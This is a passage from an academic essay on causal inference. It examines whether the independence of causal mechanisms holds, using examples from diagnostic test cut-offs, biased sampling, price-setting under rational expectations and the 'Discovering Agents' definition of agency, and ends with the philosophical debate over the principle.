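| Low | 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.19 | 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15 |
| High | 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.058 | 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.21 |

The high cut-off is better when the disease is rare, because most people are healthy and most errors are false positives. The low cut-off is better in an epidemic, and the better choice changes at a prevalence of 37.5%. Real laboratories also have an incentive to adjust the cut-off to the prevalence. In a generic example from *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes*, a test that correctly gives 90% of healthy people a negative result produces 80 false positives per thousand people tested when prevalence is 20%, and 20 when prevalence is 80%.

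The disease still causes the result, but P(T | D) now depends on P(D). When prevalence rises from 10% to 50%, the detection rate rises from 60% to 90% and the false positive rate from 2% to 20%. Every number changes in both factorisations, so we can't identify the causal direction by counting the changed factors. The factors also carry information about each other, since knowing that a clinic detects 90% of cases lets us infer that its prevalence is above 37.5%.

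We can draw this by adding the prevalence and the cut-off to the graph. The prevalence affects who is ill, and the disease and the cut-off affect the result. The clinic's policy adds an arrow from prevalence to cut-off, which makes prevalence a common cause of the disease and the result. Suppose we pool equal numbers of patients from clinics with prevalences of 10% and 50%. Among the ill, 85% test positive. But if we secretly infected patients chosen at random, only 75% would test positive, because half of them attend clinics with the high cut-off.

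If someone secretly infected everybody at a low-prevalence clinic, 60% would test positive, but if the clinic knew, it would switch to the low cut-off and 90% would test positive.

Including the cut-off makes P(T | D, cut-off) the same at every prevalence, but it moves the dependence to the clinic's rule for choosing the cut-off, which changes with how the test works. Suppose a better kit lets the high cut-off catch 80% of cases. That cut-off's error rate at 50% prevalence falls to 0.11, and the clinic now keeps it until prevalence passes 64%.

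### Why real tests vary between populations

A test's sensitivity (the share of ill people who test positive) and specificity (the share of healthy people who test negative) can differ between populations by tens of percentage points, although doctors often treat them as fixed. Specificity tends to be lower in studies with higher disease prevalence, and sensitivity tends, less consistently, to be higher.

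Sensitivity and specificity can change with prevalence even when the cut-off stays the same. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* gives two reasons: most tests cut a continuous trait into categories, and populations differ in how severe their cases are. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* models a continuous trait with a fixed threshold. In this model, changing the population's average level of the trait changes the prevalence, and as prevalence falls, sensitivity falls and specificity rises.

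In the following example, the chance of a positive result depends only on a person's condition, and a specialist clinic sees more severe and borderline cases than a general practice:

| Condition | Chance of a positive result | Share in general practice | Share in specialist clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly healthy | 5% | 70% | 20% |
| Borderline healthy | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| Mildly ill | 60% | 7% | 20% |
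| Severely ill | 95% | 3% | 30% |

In general practice, where prevalence is 10%, the test has a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 89%. In the specialist clinic, where prevalence is 50%, its sensitivity is 81% and its specificity is 80%. The test works the same way in both places, but P(T | D) changes because "ill" and "healthy" each combine two conditions, and the mix varies with the population. The mechanism acts on the four conditions, so a model that distinguishes only "ill" from "healthy" has badly chosen variables.

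Researchers can also create a dependence by the way they collect data. According to *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased*, counting missed cases as healthy in a screening trial overstates specificity, and the bias grows with prevalence. Suppose a test catches 90% of the ill and clears 80% of the healthy, but researchers count everyone who tests negative as healthy. Among 1,000 people at 10% prevalence, 730 of the 910 people counted as healthy test negative, so the estimated specificity is 80.2%. At 50% prevalence, it is 450 out of 550, or 81.8%.

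Selecting records by test result, as in the earlier study with equal numbers of positive and negative records, has a larger effect. If several studies drew different shares of positive records from the same population, each study's share would determine both its apparent prevalence and its apparent detection rate, so a reader could calculate one from the other.

### Prices that anticipate policy

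In economics, the whole public may respond to a mechanism. If money causes prices, Hoover normally expects P(L | M), the distribution of the price level given the stock of money, to stay the same when monetary policy changes. Under rational expectations the distribution changes too, because people who set prices anticipate what the central bank will do.

Suppose firms fix half of their prices in advance, based on the average money stock b that they expect, and adjust the rest to the actual stock:

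$$L = 0.5\,b + 0.5\,M + \varepsilon.$$

If the central bank raises b from 10 to 20, the average price level at any given M rises by 5. So P(L | M) changes, although firms follow the same rule as before and money still causes prices.

Hoover's other test, that price controls should leave P(M) unchanged, still works. Hoover finds the same pattern when an unobserved third factor affects both variables. The price-control test requires a period when price-setting changed and monetary policy didn't, and it would fail too if the central bank adjusted its policy to how firms set prices.

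Hendry used the instability of a conditional distribution as evidence that people look ahead instead of following a rule of thumb. Hoover points out that this inference assumes the causal direction.

### Agents as mechanisms that respond

Clinics and firms change their behaviour when they learn that the world works differently. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this responsiveness to define an agent, roughly as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions had different consequences.

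Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can head left or right across ice. It moves in the direction it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so heading right gets the cheese 70% of the time and heading left 30%. If someone starts putting the cheese mostly on the left and the mouse learns this, it will head left. It should also head left if the cheese stays mostly on the right but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually moves opposite to the direction it chose.

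Kenton and colleagues pair each ordinary variable with a second variable that represents its mechanism, and they allow arrows between mechanisms. To test for an arrow, a researcher changes one mechanism and checks whether another responds while the rest are held fixed. In the mouse example, arrows run from the mechanisms of the ice and the cheese to the mouse's decision rule. The arrows between ordinary variables run the other way, from the mouse's decision to its position, and from its position to whether it gets the cheese.

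Two further checks identify decisions and goals. If the mouse's choice no longer affected where it ended up, the mouse would stop responding to changes in the cheese's location, so it adapts for the sake of a consequence. If its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, it would stop responding to the ice, so getting the cheese is its goal and reaching a square is only a means to it. By these standards the clinic is also an agent, with the cut-off as its decision and fewer errors as its goal.

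A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A finished thermostat is not an agent either, because it would carry on as before if the heater began to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do that, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. In the earlier example of the house with the open window, the match between the mechanisms also came from the engineer.

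Mechanisms can also become linked because a program learns from data. Kenton and colleagues discuss a system that recommends content to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user. If that model learned from past clicks, the way people react to recommendations affects its predictions and therefore what the system recommends. An earlier analysis had judged the design safe because the system seemed to have no incentive to change people's opinions, but its graph doesn't show whether this link exists.

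Under this definition, independence is still the normal case. Kenton and colleagues prove that their method correctly identifies agents by assuming that only decisions have mechanisms that respond for the sake of a consequence. They call this assumption a weak form of the independence principle. They conclude that the full principle fails for an agent's decision rule and for any mechanism relevant to it, so methods based on the principle apply only to systems without agents.

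That seems stricter than necessary. A clinic where prevalence rises from 10% to 30% has no reason to change its cut-off, and a clinic that hasn't noticed an epidemic can't respond to it. The dependence appears only when agents learn of a change large enough to alter their decision, though many changes in economic policy meet both conditions.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. If we draw the mouse's situation with the same arrows but don't label any variables as mechanisms, their method no longer finds an agent. The clinic example is ambiguous in the same way, since prevalence could be a mechanism or just another cause of the cut-off.

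### Law, default or rule for choosing variables?

The independence principle can't be a law of nature, since the clinic's ordinary practice violates it. Woodward claims only that independence is an empirical feature of many systems, and that "nothing guarantees" it. He also uses it as a guide to choosing variables. If supposedly separate causes have an unexplained correlation, the model is unfinished, and it may help to choose different variables, for example by replacing "ill" and "healthy" with four conditions.

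Elliott and Lange (2022), in *Running it up the flagpole to see if anyone salutes*, doubt that a regularity of this kind could give causation its direction. They imagine a world in which two kinds of particle sometimes come into existence in separate places. By law, the chances of the two events rise and fall together, so the events are statistically dependent even though neither affects the other. Each particle would still affect its neighbours in the usual direction. This example concerns independence between causes. Elliott and Lange are less sure that anyone could describe a world without independence between laws and the values they apply to.

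In *Responses* (2022), Woodward answers that a principle that is usually true can support inferences wherever it is true, whether or not it holds in other possible worlds. People developed causal thinking in a world with many independent causes, and it is unclear how that thinking would apply in a world that systematically lacked such independence.

Elliott and Lange's example is a good reason not to define causation by independence, but researchers can still use independence as evidence. The principle works best as a default. A researcher can assume that mechanisms with separate histories are independent, and should drop that assumption on learning that someone or something has matched the mechanisms to each other.

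### Does every failure reveal another causal link?

Defenders of the principle can reply that the clinic's mechanisms were never separate, because prevalence affected the cut-off. Janzing and colleagues can give the same reply, since they derive their postulate from the assumption that things in nature share algorithmic information only if they are causally related. A failure of independence then reveals a causal link between the mechanisms, much as information shared between the factors in both directions of factorisation can point to a confounder.

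The reply fits the clinic and the firms. It fits the selected records less well, because the dependence there came from the researcher's choice and no mechanism affected another. In the specialist clinic, the problem was that P(T | D) didn't describe a single mechanism. If defenders may blame a hidden link, the sampling or the choice of variables, they can explain away any dependence, and no data could refute the principle in its general form.

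However, each particular explanation can be tested. If prevalence affects accuracy only through the cut-off, and a regulator fixes the cut-off, accuracy should stay the same in the next epidemic. If severity explains the variation, equally ill patients should test positive equally often in general practice and in the specialist clinic. A defender whose explanation fails its test can propose another, but simply claiming that there must be some link gives no prediction to test.

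The reply is least useful to someone trying to infer a causal direction, because they have to assume in advance that there is no further link. Suppose a clinic wants its test results to mean the same thing whatever the prevalence of the disease, and adjusts its test so that 80% of people who test positive and 5% of people who test negative are ill. At a prevalence of 10%, it can do this by detecting 53% of the ill and wrongly flagging 1.5% of the healthy. At 50%, it has to detect 96% and flag 24%. Between these two situations, P(D) and P(T | D) both change, but in the other factorisation only P(T) changes and P(D | T) stays the same. A researcher who looked for the factorisation with fewer changes would conclude that test results cause the disease. Finding out about the clinic's policy afterwards would save the principle, but would not have prevented the wrong inference.
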